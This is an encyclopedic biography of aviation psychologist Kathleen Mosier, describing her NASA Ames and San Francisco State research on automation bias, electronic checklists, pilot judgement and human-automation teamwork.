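# Kathleen L. Mosier: aviation psychologist at NASA Ames and San Francisco State University

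## Education and first research at NASA Ames, to 1993

Kathleen L. Mosier is an American psychologist who studies how pilots, astronauts and other expert crews make decisions with automated equipment. She is an emeritus professor at San Francisco State University. Researchers know her mainly for "automation bias", a term she and the psychologist Linda Skitka coined for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of carefully searching for and checking information. San Francisco State University's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges* describes NASA-funded work she led on how astronauts and ground staff can cooperate when their messages take minutes to arrive.

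### Training and early employment

In *Fellow Profile*, a questionnaire for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Mosier lists master's degrees in English and psychology and a doctorate in industrial and organizational psychology. She earned the doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, according to IETI's biography, *Prof. Dr. Kathleen Mosier*. Before her research career, she worked as a flight attendant for Trans World Airlines.

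Mosier entered human factors through an internship at NASA's Ames Research Center, at Moffett Field in California. Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment, procedures and each other, and of how to design equipment and procedures to suit people. Mosier calls it "a revelation" that she could combine the new field with aviation, which she already loved, and she advises newcomers to work in a domain they feel strongly about. When asked which articles in the journal *Human Factors* had influenced her most, she named those of Christopher Wickens, Nadine Sarter and Gary Klein. Wickens worked on attention, Sarter on pilots' misunderstandings of their automation, and Klein on how experienced people decide under pressure. Mosier's own research deals with all three subjects.

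She trained in aerospace human factors at Ames and, according to IETI, has researched expert teams, automation and decision making since 1990. Her title at Ames was Senior Research Scientist. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on their joint research, gives Mosier's affiliation before her move to San Francisco State as "NASA Ames Research Center/San Jose State University Foundation". Flight Safety Foundation (1991) gave the same San José foundation as the affiliation of Asaf Degani, who wrote a study of checklists for Ames and soon became one of her co-authors.

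### Why NASA was studying cockpit automation

Automation had been reducing the size of airline crews for decades by the time Mosier arrived. Billings (1991) describes the steps in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, an Ames report on designing automation around the pilot. Better radios made the radio operator unnecessary, and automatic navigation systems then replaced the navigator. Later devices that helped manage the flight path and aircraft systems made it feasible to certify large airliners for two pilots instead of the earlier crew of three.

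The newer aircraft had a glass cockpit, a flight deck in which computers and electronic screens have replaced most of the separate dials. A dial shows one measured quantity, but a computer can combine many measurements, select what to display, and report that something is wrong. A computer that does this is an automated decision aid, a system that detects events, diagnoses them or recommends what an operator should do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues give the examples of calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating, and detecting and diagnosing malfunctions. Some aircraft of the period also acted automatically on what their computers detected or inferred. The McDonnell-Douglas MD-11, which was entering service when Billings wrote, rearranged its own subsystems after certain hardware failures, and in some phases of flight it adjusted aircraft and engine settings to match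 the pilots' inferred intentions.

Safety was one of the main reasons for all this equipment. Investigators attributed many accidents to human error, and, as Skitka recounts, the industry and federal agencies responded by pressing for more automation. The safety record generally supported them, since accident rates in United States air transport had stayed level or fallen during the ten years that two-pilot automated aircraft had been flying. Billings found no evidence that flying had become less safe, and cited the clear benefit of the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents fell sharply after airliners began to carry the system in 1975.

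Billings was worried by a smaller set of accidents in which the automation, or the crew's handling of it, seemed to have played a part. A Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas took off after their crews had apparently failed to check the aircraft's configuration (the position of flaps and other movable surfaces). Each aircraft had a device to warn of this mistake, but neither device gave a warning. On an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore, the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that did not permit safe flight in the circumstances. On a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco, an automatic system reached the limit of what it could do, and neither the equipment nor the crew revealed this in time.

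Billings found a possible explanation for cases like Detroit and Dallas in reports of lesser incidents. Manufacturers had installed altitude alerts and configuration warnings to catch occasional mistakes by pilots who had already made the checks. After the warnings had worked reliably for long periods, pilots had begun to rely on them instead of making the checks.

An example with invented figures shows why that matters. If a pilot overlooks a wrong flap setting one time in a hundred, and a warning device independently fails one time in a hundred, both fail together one time in ten thousand. If the pilot stops checking because the device exists, the wrong setting goes unnoticed one time in a hundred, as often as it would without the device. Accident and incident reports cannot show how often pilots rely on warnings this way, because nobody files a report when the warning works. From the reports,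 researchers could only suspect that reliable equipment was changing what pilots did, and they needed an experiment to test this.

There was also institutional pressure for such experiments. The Air Transport Association, the American airlines' trade body, had put aircraft automation first in its national plan for human factors research. It complained that engineers had spent the 1970s and early 1980s automating as much as they could, without any scientific account of which tasks should be automated and which left to the pilot. Airlines also expected passenger numbers to rise by 75 per cent by the end of the century, so even a constant accident rate would have meant more accidents.

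### The 1992 study of electronic checklists

The checklist was a good place to look for the effect. It is among the oldest and simplest decision aids on the flight deck, a list of actions that the crew works through before take-off, before landing or in an emergency. United States regulations require airlines to provide an approved checklist procedure for each type of aircraft, designed so that crew members need not rely on memory for the items to be checked. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, had cited improper checklist use in several recent crashes.

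NASA was already researching the problem. Degani had worked with Earl Wiener of the University of Miami on field studies of how 42 air crews used their paper checklists on ordinary flights. Degani's *Curriculum Vitae* also includes a 1989 master's thesis on the subject. One attraction of an electronic checklist was that, unlike paper, it could keep track of skipped items.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) asked in *Electronic Checklists* what else such a system might change. They compared crews' performance using two types of electronic checklist and the traditional paper one in a simulated flight where the crew had to deal with an engine shutdown. Mosier presented the work with Degani and Everett Palmer, a researcher at Ames, at the Human Factors Society's annual meeting in Atlanta.

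A year earlier, Degani and Palmer (1991) had described two such designs in *Electronic checklists*. Their paper covered one portion of a larger experiment, and the 1992 paper probably reports another, since both compare two electronic checklists with a paper one and share two authors. In the 1991 account, twelve crews from one major airline flew NASA's Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator through a routine short-haul trip of four legs. The researchers used line-oriented simulation, in which a crew flies a complete trip much as it would on the airline's schedule instead of practising isolated manoeuvres.

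The checklists differed in how much of the work they left to the pilots:

- The paper list was the control condition. Nothing on a sheet of paper changes as the crew works through it, so a pilot who wants to know whether a step has taken effect has to look at the switch or the instrument concerned.
- With the "manual-sensed" electronic list, the crew had to acknowledge the completion of each item by hand.
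- The "automatic-sensed" list marked items as complete by itself, and the crew did not have to acknowledge anything.

With the last design, a pilot can learn the state of the aircraft from the system itself or from the checklist's report on that system, which is quicker to read. As long as the report is correct, a pilot who reads only the report misses nothing and will see no reason to check the system.

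An engine emergency is a severe test of that habit. Before shutting anything down, the crew has to work out which engine is in trouble and how badly, because a mistake can leave the aircraft without thrust it still needs. In the simulated engine fire, the automated checklist gave the pilots wrong advice, and they had to compare it with the engine instruments to catch the error.

In the same study, Mosier and her co-authors also compared crews who performed the procedure from memory with crews who used the checklist. Pilots commonly memorize the first steps of an emergency drill so that they can act without delay. This comparison did not concern computers, so the paper does more than evaluate a product.

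Mosier and colleagues concluded that making a procedure more automatic "will discourage information gathering" and may lead to dangerous errors. They applied this both to steps recalled from memory and to checklists that lead crews to rely on the displayed state of a system instead of checking the system itself. A pilot who runs through a memorised drill moves from one action to the next without asking whether the situation fits the drill. A pilot with an automatic-sensed list can pass over the same question just as quickly, because the screen appears to have answered it. On this reading, the fault lies in removing the moments when a crew would otherwise have looked at the aircraft, not in the electronics as such.

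Degani and Palmer had come to a related view from the design side. The automatic-sensed checklist was meant to provide fully redundant monitoring, with the pilots carrying out and checking the procedure and the computer checking it as well. They presented evidence that this redundancy might have a drawback. Billings had seen the same problem in incident reports, and Degani and Palmer studied it under controlled conditions by varying the type of checklist.

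A list that keeps track of skipped items addresses a real cause of accidents, so none of this justifies going back to paper. Mosier and her colleagues granted that electronic systems may solve some problems while creating others. The manual-sensed design looks like a sensible compromise, since it keeps the computer's record and still requires the pilot to act on every item. But a pilot can press the button without looking at the instrument, and can acknowledge an item out of habit as easily as recite it from memory.

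The evidence was also thin. If the 1992 results do come from the twelve crews of the earlier paper, an even division would have put only four crews on each type of checklist, and the comparison between memory and checklist would have had to use the same small group. One crew's decision would then shift the result for its checklist by 25 percentage points. All twelve crews came from one airline, with one set of habits and training. The published wording was suitably careful, describing results that "suggest" an effect which "may" lead to errors.

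The simulator emergency also differed from the accidents at Detroit and Dallas in a way that became important for Mosier's later work. In those accidents the automated device gave no warning and the crews did not notice the problem, whereas in the simulator the aid gave a wrong answer. A pilot who has stopped checking is vulnerable to both situations, but a crew might well be good at handling one and poor at handling the other, and the checklist study had tested only how crews handled a wrong answer.

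## The automation bias experiments with Linda Skitka, 1994 to 2001

Mosier studied both situations with Linda Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They defined an omission error as failing to respond to an event because the automated aid did not report it, and a commission error as following a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The take-offs at Detroit and Dallas look like omission errors, while following a checklist's wrong advice to shut down an engine would be a commission error.

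Mosier and Skitka attributed both errors to automation bias, in which people use the automated cue as a mental shortcut, or heuristic. A heuristic saves effort and is usually right, so people also use it in cases where it fails. Skitka likewise expected reliance on automated aids to produce good results most of the time, but errors when it was indiscriminate.

Skitka's group in Chicago tested undergraduates, who performed a simplified flight task on a desktop computer for course credit. In Mosier's studies at Ames, professional pilots flew simulated flights. Students were easier to recruit, which let Skitka compare many conditions, and the pilots' results showed whether experienced people made the same errors.

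Mosier counts the term "automation bias" among her main contributions to the field, and the titles of her joint papers with Skitka show roughly when it came into use. The term is not in the title of *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994), which Mosier and Skitka co-authored, or in the title of a book chapter the two wrote that year. It was in print by August 1996, when *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) still put it in quotation marks and called the bias "possible". Mosier was first author of another 1996 conference paper with the term in its title. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) credits the term to the pilot study that Mosier and Skitka published in 1998, at least two years after it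 first appeared in print.

### The experiment with 80 students

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published their best-known student experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA describes it in detail. Each of 80 students sat at a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, the student continuously used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle. Another quarter showed a map on which the aircraft passed a series of waypoints, and the student had to press a button at each. The third quarter showed gauges whose pointers occasionally drifted into a red zone, and the student then had ten seconds to press the right button.

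For half of the students, the last quarter displayed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The other half had no aid and relied on the map and gauges.

The eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long, contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid might fail in either way, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. A student who checked the map and gauges every time therefore had all the information needed for a perfect score.

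The averages per student were as follows:

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 that the aid did not report | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | not applicable | 3.92 |
| Correct responses, of the 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the six critical events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The events were identical for both groups, so task difficulty cannot explain the gap. Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in that analysis, one followed none of them and nine followed all six.

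Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them with the 88 ordinary events, which far outnumbered the failures. The table shows that with the aid there were about 13 more correct responses per hundred events when it worked, and about 52 fewer per hundred when it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would be worse than none. The true threshold may be higher, because people who saw that many failures would presumably check more often. But this rough estimate treats every event as equally important, and on a real flight one missed warning can matter more than many well-timed radio calls.

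In the trade press, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) wrote that the gap in performance should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. The experiment is weak support for that conclusion, because the participants were undergraduates who had practised a computer task for ten minutes, and they scored higher with the aid than without it.

More surprisingly, the students with the aid underrated it in the questionnaire at the end of the experiment, although they had relied on it heavily. On average they estimated that it had reported about 81 per cent of events, when it had reported 94 per cent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount.

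Students' opinions of the aid were still related to their errors when Skitka compared one student with another. Those who thought it had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors (zero would mean no relation, and −1 a perfect inverse one). Students who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66 respectively. Distrust may have protected students from errors, but the errors may have shaped their opinions just as much, because they answered after the task and someone who had caught several wrong instructions would naturally report having seen more of them.

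Students with and without the aid found the task equally difficult and reported equal effort. Those with the aid were also no better at tracking the moving circle, so any attention they saved by not checking the gauges did not improve their performance elsewhere.

### Professional pilots and accountability

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published a study of pilots who already flew glass-cockpit aircraft, to test whether students made errors only because they lacked a pilot's habit of cross-checking. The simulated flights included opportunities for omission and commission errors, including a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots made both kinds of error, according to a review by Alberdi and colleagues.

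The researchers also wanted to know whether accountability, the expectation of having to answer for one's performance, would reduce automation bias. In 1996 Burdick and colleagues had reported that, in two groups of participants, those who saw themselves as accountable were less likely to show the bias. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were, but this made no significant difference to performance. They then looked back through the data and found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often against other cues and made fewer errors.

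These findings are compatible, but they offer an airline little practical help. Pilots who felt responsible tended to make fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempt to make pilots accountable did not improve their performance. The link may not be causal, since a conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments. Researchers are also more likely to find chance patterns in analyses they devise after seeing the results than in ones they planned.

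When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, some of them remembered cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. A pilot who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning could sincerely describe supporting evidence that no instrument had displayed. A crew's account of a real incident may likewise make a decision look more carefully checked than it was.

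### Crews and training

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka found reasons in social psychology to expect a second person to help, and reasons to expect the opposite. Two people have more chances to spot a problem, and people often perform better in company, but they also tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment she cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

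Skitka's group tested 144 students on the same flight task, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Everyone had the aid, which again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

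The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's directives against the map and gauges, and told others that they had to. They taught the remaining students about automation bias, explaining omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and also told them to verify every directive. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each directive on the screen.

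Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events, and neither a partner, the "Verify" prompt, nor any of the training changed that significantly. They followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, but training about automation bias reduced that number. Students who received it followed 2.59, compared with 3.84 among those who had learned only that they could check. Those ordered to verify everything followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

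Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the comparison of crews and individuals in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. They reported the same pattern, with training reducing commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives the operator an occasion to check, while an unreported event can be caught only by scanning the instruments for the whole flight. The trained students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

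The experiment shows only that a distracted partner did not help, because the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic and could not press the buttons themselves. Real co-pilots are often busy too, but crew members have trained to monitor and challenge each other. Two-pilot professional crews also showed automation bias in a companion study at Ames. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not show how much difference the second pilot made. Mosier, Skitka and two co-authors published *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, a paper on professional crews, in 2001.

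### Why people follow wrong instructions

The flight-task experiments did not show whether students who made commission errors had failed to look at the gauge, or had looked, seen that it contradicted the aid, and believed the aid anyway. Skitka thought the difference mattered for prevention, since it is easier to get people to look at a gauge than to change their belief that computers are more likely to be right.

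She tested this with three written scenarios. In the first, based on the engine emergency in the 1992 checklist study, 70 students imagined an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, under varying conditions of computer reliability, gauge reliability and distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, meaning no overall preference. A scenario about an overheating car (69 students) gave −0.01, and one about a nuclear reactor (61 students) gave 0.04.

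Skitka concluded that people do not discount ordinary instruments when both sources are equally easy to see, and that the students in the flight task had probably failed to look. She called this the "most encouraging news" of the research because better displays and training could address it. The inference is indirect, though, because the scenarios stated the reliability of each source and involved no joystick or time pressure. People who weigh evidence sensibly on paper may still defer to a computer when they are busy.

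The car and reactor scenarios also exposed a complication in the earlier experiments. In the flight task, the aid usually recommended acting when the gauges indicated that no action, or a different one, was needed. A student who preferred acting to waiting would therefore have made the same errors as one who trusted the computer. To separate these explanations, Skitka had the computer recommend action for half of the students and the gauges indicate it for the other half. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one, so the students leaned towards whichever source favoured a shutdown. In the car scenario, students showed this preference for action when it was safe to pull over, but not in a dangerous neighbourhood.

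Some of the commission errors in the flight task may therefore have had less to do with automation than the term "automation bias" suggests. Skitka acknowledged the problem and called for follow-up tests in more realistic simulations. The problem does not affect the omission errors, because in those cases the bias led people to do nothing.

### Later disputes over the concept

Human factors researchers already called poor monitoring of automatic equipment "complacency." Skitka argued that her results were different. The students without an aid had caught nearly all the critical events, so she ruled out a general tendency to be inattentive. But many researchers use "complacency" to mean inattention caused by the automation itself, which is close to what she found.

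Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. In their model, both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the characteristics of the automation. This agrees with Skitka's view that omission and commission errors are at bottom failures of vigilance, but it also allows for a person looking straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Skitka's scenarios could not detect this kind of lapse, because the experimenters had confirmed that the students understood both the computer's recommendation and that of the gauges before they made any choices. If such lapses occur in the cockpit, making people look at the gauges will not be enough. The pilots who remembered non-existent cues at least show that what people expect to see can influence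 what they report having seen.

Alberdi and colleagues argued that words such as "over-reliance" and "complacency" put the blame on the operator and lead designers to prescribe training when the cause may lie elsewhere. Their main evidence came from breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-ray images and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The software helped some specialists with some cases but made other decisions worse, even among specialists who said they distrusted it.

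Several of the mechanisms they propose do not require complacency. When software marks many harmless spots, checking them takes time, and readers may learn to dismiss correct marks along with the false ones. Readers may also want stronger evidence before treating an unmarked spot as suspicious, to keep the number of recalls manageable. A reader who has learned that unmarked images are usually healthy can reasonably infer that a particular one is healthy, but will sometimes be wrong. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, making readers record a provisional decision before they see the marks might encourage a full search but would add to the time pressure.

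The argument about reasonable conclusions applies well to Skitka's students. The aid failed to report an event about once every eleven minutes, so a student who watched the gauges constantly would rarely have found anything the aid had missed. The argument applies less well to commission errors, where the aid had already directed attention to an event and a glance at an accurate instrument would have shown the mistake. The review deals only with omission errors, so it does little to challenge Mosier and Skitka's findings on commission errors. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, later gave her own account of why intuition fails in electronic cockpits, based on coherence, meaning consistency with all the available data.

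The concept has since spread well beyond aviation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 policy paper from Georgetown University, applies it to artificial intelligence and links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The paper also uses the word "overreliance", which Alberdi and colleagues had advised against. In philosophy, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes an account based on mental shortcuts from one based on excessive trust, and relates the bias to autonomy and moral agency. The 80-student experiment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the trust account, because those students relied on an aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

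## Pilot judgement and the San Francisco State years, from the late 1990s to 2017

Mosier left Ames for San Francisco State University in the late 1990s, while the automation bias experiments were still going on. Skitka mentions the new post as recent in the final report to NASA on their four years of joint work. Mosier became a professor of psychology at SF State, and the university's *Faculty & Staff* page lists her as emerita since 2016. She continued to publish under SF State's name after that.

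The experiments had shown that people with an automated aid often fail to check it. At San Francisco State, Mosier worked on the more general question of what kind of thinking a computerized cockpit requires of pilots and whether experience prepares them for it.

### Correspondence and coherence

Her answer uses two terms from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Correspondence is how closely a judgement matches the facts of the outside world. A pilot who looks out of the window to judge the distance to a runway aims for correspondence and has to combine several cues, any of which may mislead. Coherence is how consistent a judgement is with all the available data and with sound reasoning. A pilot aims for coherence when checking that the flight mode, engine readings and navigation display agree with each other and with what they should show at that stage of the flight.

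Psychologists had usually measured coherence against mathematical standards such as the laws of probability. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, argued that automated cockpits need a different definition because their pilots work mainly with exact readings instead of uncertain cues. They defined a pilot's judgement as coherent if it uses all the relevant information logically and consistently.

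Mosier's 2002 book chapter *Automation and cognition*, on "maintaining coherence in the electronic cockpit", opens with a news report about the crash of a Gulf Air A320. According to the report, some earlier Airbus crashes had followed pilots' mistakes in entering data or in judging what the aircraft could do. She developed the argument in her 2009 paper, which traces how flying changed. Early airmail pilots often followed railway tracks, and their aircraft had one landing light slanted downwards to make the rails easier to see at night. The pilots avoided cloud and unbroken darkness, where their senses could deceive them. Instruments such as the artificial horizon then let pilots fly without seeing the ground, and a modern airliner can navigate a whole route without any outside reference.

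The aircraft still has to avoid mountains, so correspondence remains the goal. But a pilot in cloud cannot compare the displays with the terrain and has to rely on the displays agreeing with each other. Mosier therefore called coherence in the cockpit the main route to correspondence with the outside world. This works only if the instruments are accurate and cover everything that matters. In her example, agreement among all the systems during a landing does not help if a truck has stalled on the runway.

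### A descent in the wrong mode

Mosier illustrated the problem with an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Its pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot treated a descent command as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode, and the crew appear to have left it in vertical speed mode, where "−33" means a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate until it hit mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport.

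At an assumed ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,200 feet a minute, so on a 3.3-degree slope it would descend about 880 feet a minute (15,200 × tan 3.3°). A descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute is nearly four times too fast.

The number the pilots had dialled in closely resembled the right one. To catch the mistake from the cockpit, they had to compare the number with the mode label or the actual rate of descent and notice that the two did not fit the plan. The pilots' picture of the situation seemed consistent, but one detail changed the meaning of the rest. Mosier called this kind of failure a coherence error.

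Hammond also placed ways of thinking on a continuum from intuition to analysis, with common sense near the middle. Intuition is quick and involves no conscious steps, while analysis follows steps that a person can explain and defend. A pilot might judge the clouds ahead by intuition, analyze a printed forecast, and use both ways of thinking to decide whether to turn back. Mosier argued that coherence requires analysis because pilots have to interpret numbers and modes.

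Analytical judgements are usually accurate but occasionally very wrong, whereas errors of intuition tend to follow a bell curve, with many moderate misses. A pilot estimating a descent by eye would seldom be exactly right, but would be unlikely to choose a rate four times too high.

### What experts can recognize

Gary Klein's model of "recognition-primed" decision making gives intuition a larger role. According to the model, experts pick out the important cues in a situation, recognize a familiar pattern and do what has worked before. This explains much of what good pilots do. A novice may need calculations to decide when to start descending, while an experienced pilot can tell by looking outside.

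Mosier accepted this for judgements about the physical world. In a 2004 study of pilots' incident reports, she and Jacobson found that pilots facing traffic problems in good visibility tended to react intuitively to patterns of cues. With equipment problems, they were more likely to check and cross-check their instruments. Intuition can also become essential when the technology fails. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulics, and its crew had to fly it largely by intuition because its systems no longer formed a consistent whole.

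Her disagreement with the recognition view concerned electronic displays. The same figure can mean different things in different modes, and the information needed to tell which meaning applies may be on another page. An expert who recognizes a pattern too soon may never look for it. Mosier and colleagues cited a 1994 experiment by Victor Riley, in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automation after it had failed. In the 1998 automation bias study, more experienced pilots were also more prone to the bias. Experienced pilots have also had more years of seeing the equipment work, so neither result shows that experience itself causes overreliance.

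Klein's later work also went beyond quick recognition. In 2007, he and his colleagues described how people deliberately make sense of a situation by fitting information to a "frame", an explanation drawn from experience. Mosier and her co-authors thought this account applied to pilots. The two sides therefore agree that experts sometimes analyse, and differ mainly over how far to trust recognition when the cues are on a screen.

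Coherence errors may be less common than Mosier believed. She wrote in 2009 that many, "if not most", judgement errors in electronic cockpits were of this kind. Yet the 2012 report cites an analysis by Jones and Endsley (1996), who found that pilots often overlooked or misinterpreted important cues but less often failed to combine the information they had. On that evidence, training pilots to notice cues should come first. Mosier could reply that coherence includes finding all the relevant data, so a pilot who overlooks a mode label has also made a coherence error. But a definition that covers failures of both attention and reasoning makes her claim hard to test.

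Another study in the report supports her more clearly. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that pilots often looked straight at the display of the current mode and did not notice that the mode was inappropriate. They missed it because they misunderstood the system. This weakens Skitka's hope that commission errors come mainly from not looking, at least where a display needs interpretation. A pilot needs little knowledge to read a gauge in a red zone, but has to know what a mode does to recognize from its label that something is wrong.

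### Time pressure and display design

If coherence takes careful analysis, pilots should have most trouble achieving it when short of time. Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested this by asking pilots to diagnose problems with and without time pressure, sometimes with indicators that contradicted each other. Pilots generally responded well to contradictions by taking longer, consulting more information and double-checking more of it. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Contradictory indicators made the effect of time pressure worse.

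Mosier thought display design added to the difficulty. Designers had long preferred pictures to numbers. An attitude indicator, for example, shows a pair of wings instead of the degrees of roll. She acknowledged that pictures let pilots spot some abnormal states quickly, but they also encourage pilots to rely on intuition, even when the underlying data needs analysis. She summed this up as "apparent intuitiveness, real analysis". Showing pilots all the data would not solve the problem, because they could not process it in time. She thought perhaps the most important research question was how to ensure enough analysis without overloading the pilot.

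### Research with Ute Fischer

Much of Mosier's later aviation research was with Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They published a research review, *Judgment and Decision Making by Individuals and Teams* (2010), and edited *Informed by Knowledge* (2011), a book on expert performance in complex situations. With Judith Orasanu of Ames, they also advised the Federal Aviation Administration on NextGen, its programme to modernize American air traffic. The plans gave pilots more responsibility for keeping their distance from other aircraft, including on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways when they could not see out.

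Their 2012 report describes an experiment by Verma and colleagues (2011) that shows how familiarity can help or mislead pilots in such a system. Pilots followed another aircraft towards San Francisco, keeping 15 seconds behind it. One display showed positions, and the other showed a prediction that resembled a symbol pilots already used for altitude. With current automation, pilots rated the prediction display as slightly less work than the position display, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). With new automation that controlled speed, the prediction display was more work. Mosier and her co-authors warned that pilots might recognize a display and use it as before without noticing that its function had changed.

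They wanted training to explain how automation works, since courses mostly taught pilots which buttons to press. In one study they cited, students at a professional pilot academy received 18 hours of classroom teaching on the principles of cockpit automation, then averaged between 82 and 91 per cent in a written exam and a simulator flight. The students had learned the material, but a test at the end of a course cannot show whether they would catch an unexpected error years later. The report also recommended that crew members monitor and challenge the automation, as they were already expected to do with each other.

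In *Aviation Decision Making Issues and Outcomes* (2012), Mosier, Fischer and colleagues drew evidence about actual flights from reports by the National Transportation Safety Board and from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts from pilots and others. The sources complement each other, because accident files contain few of the decisions that prevented an accident, and voluntary reports include only what the crew noticed and chose to tell. Four of the co-authors also worked with Mosier at San Francisco State on *NASA NextGen Flightdeck Research* (2013), which introduced a database of NASA's findings on NextGen.

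Mosier and Fischer then studied how pilots expect automation to affect their work. They wrote *Impact of automation, task and context features on pilots' perception* with collaborators including Frank Durso, Karen Feigh and Dan Morrow. In a related journal article, *Automation, Task, and Context Features*, professional pilots read descriptions of crews using flight-deck automation. The researchers systematically varied the automation's interface, the task and the circumstances, and asked the pilots to rate the mental demands and predict what the crew would do.

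The automation's features affected the pilots' ratings of workload, how well crews would manage their tasks, and the potential for automation-related errors. The features' effect on situation awareness, a crew's grasp of what is happening, seemed to depend on the task. Unanticipated tasks affected more of the ratings than operational stressors did. The researchers concluded that a technically small change may still matter a great deal to the people using the system.

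Written scenarios let researchers compare many combinations of features that would be expensive to simulate, but they measure pilots' expectations rather than their behaviour, and the two can differ widely. Skitka's students relied heavily on an aid they underrated, and the 2012 report notes that people are very poor at predicting whether they will notice a change. The ratings are probably a better guide to workload, which pilots can feel, than to errors, which they may not know they have made. In 2015, Durso, Mosier, Fischer and colleagues published another paper on how the consequences of working with automation relate to one another.

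### Automation as a teammate

In *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (2017), a NASA report written with Barbara Burian of Ames and Janeen Kochan of the firm Aviation Research, Training, and Services, Mosier and Fischer asked what it would take for a machine to work with pilots as a team member. The report begins with two engine emergencies.

In November 2010 an engine of a Qantas A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. For more than 90 minutes, the crew worked through a huge number of alerts on the electronic monitoring system, which often directed them to repeat completed actions even as a fuel leak increasingly unbalanced the aircraft. They eventually set its instructions aside and focused on finding out what still worked, which allowed them to plan a successful emergency landing.

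The second case involved older technology. On an American Airlines MD-82 leaving St Louis in September 2007, a light showed that an engine's starter valve had stuck open. The pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not consult the relevant checklist. When the engine caught fire, they interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were turning back. Investigators concluded that delaying critical steps, including shutting off fuel to the engine, contributed to the failures that followed.

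The Qantas crew had more instructions than they could use, and the American crew had a warning light that they could not interpret. According to the report, the A380's system lacked the ability to assess the wider situation and adapt its instructions to it. The report also says that future accidents were likely to resemble these two, with many linked failures, confusion and extreme workload.

The report uses a single abbreviation for an "Automation/Autonomous System" and applies its lessons about teamwork to both automation and autonomy, without sharply separating the two. It gives more weight to the relationship between person and machine than to that distinction, and contrasts supervisory control, in which a person directs and oversees the machine, with teamwork, in which the two depend on each other.

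For the second arrangement, the report takes effective human teams as its model. Their members must decide what information to pass on, when, and how to keep it brief. They must also share an understanding of the task, monitor each other's work, help when needed, and adapt as conditions change. The report considers what these requirements, along with leadership and mutual trust, would mean for a machine. By that standard, the A380's monitoring system was a poor teammate, because it kept giving instructions without accounting for what the crew had already done.

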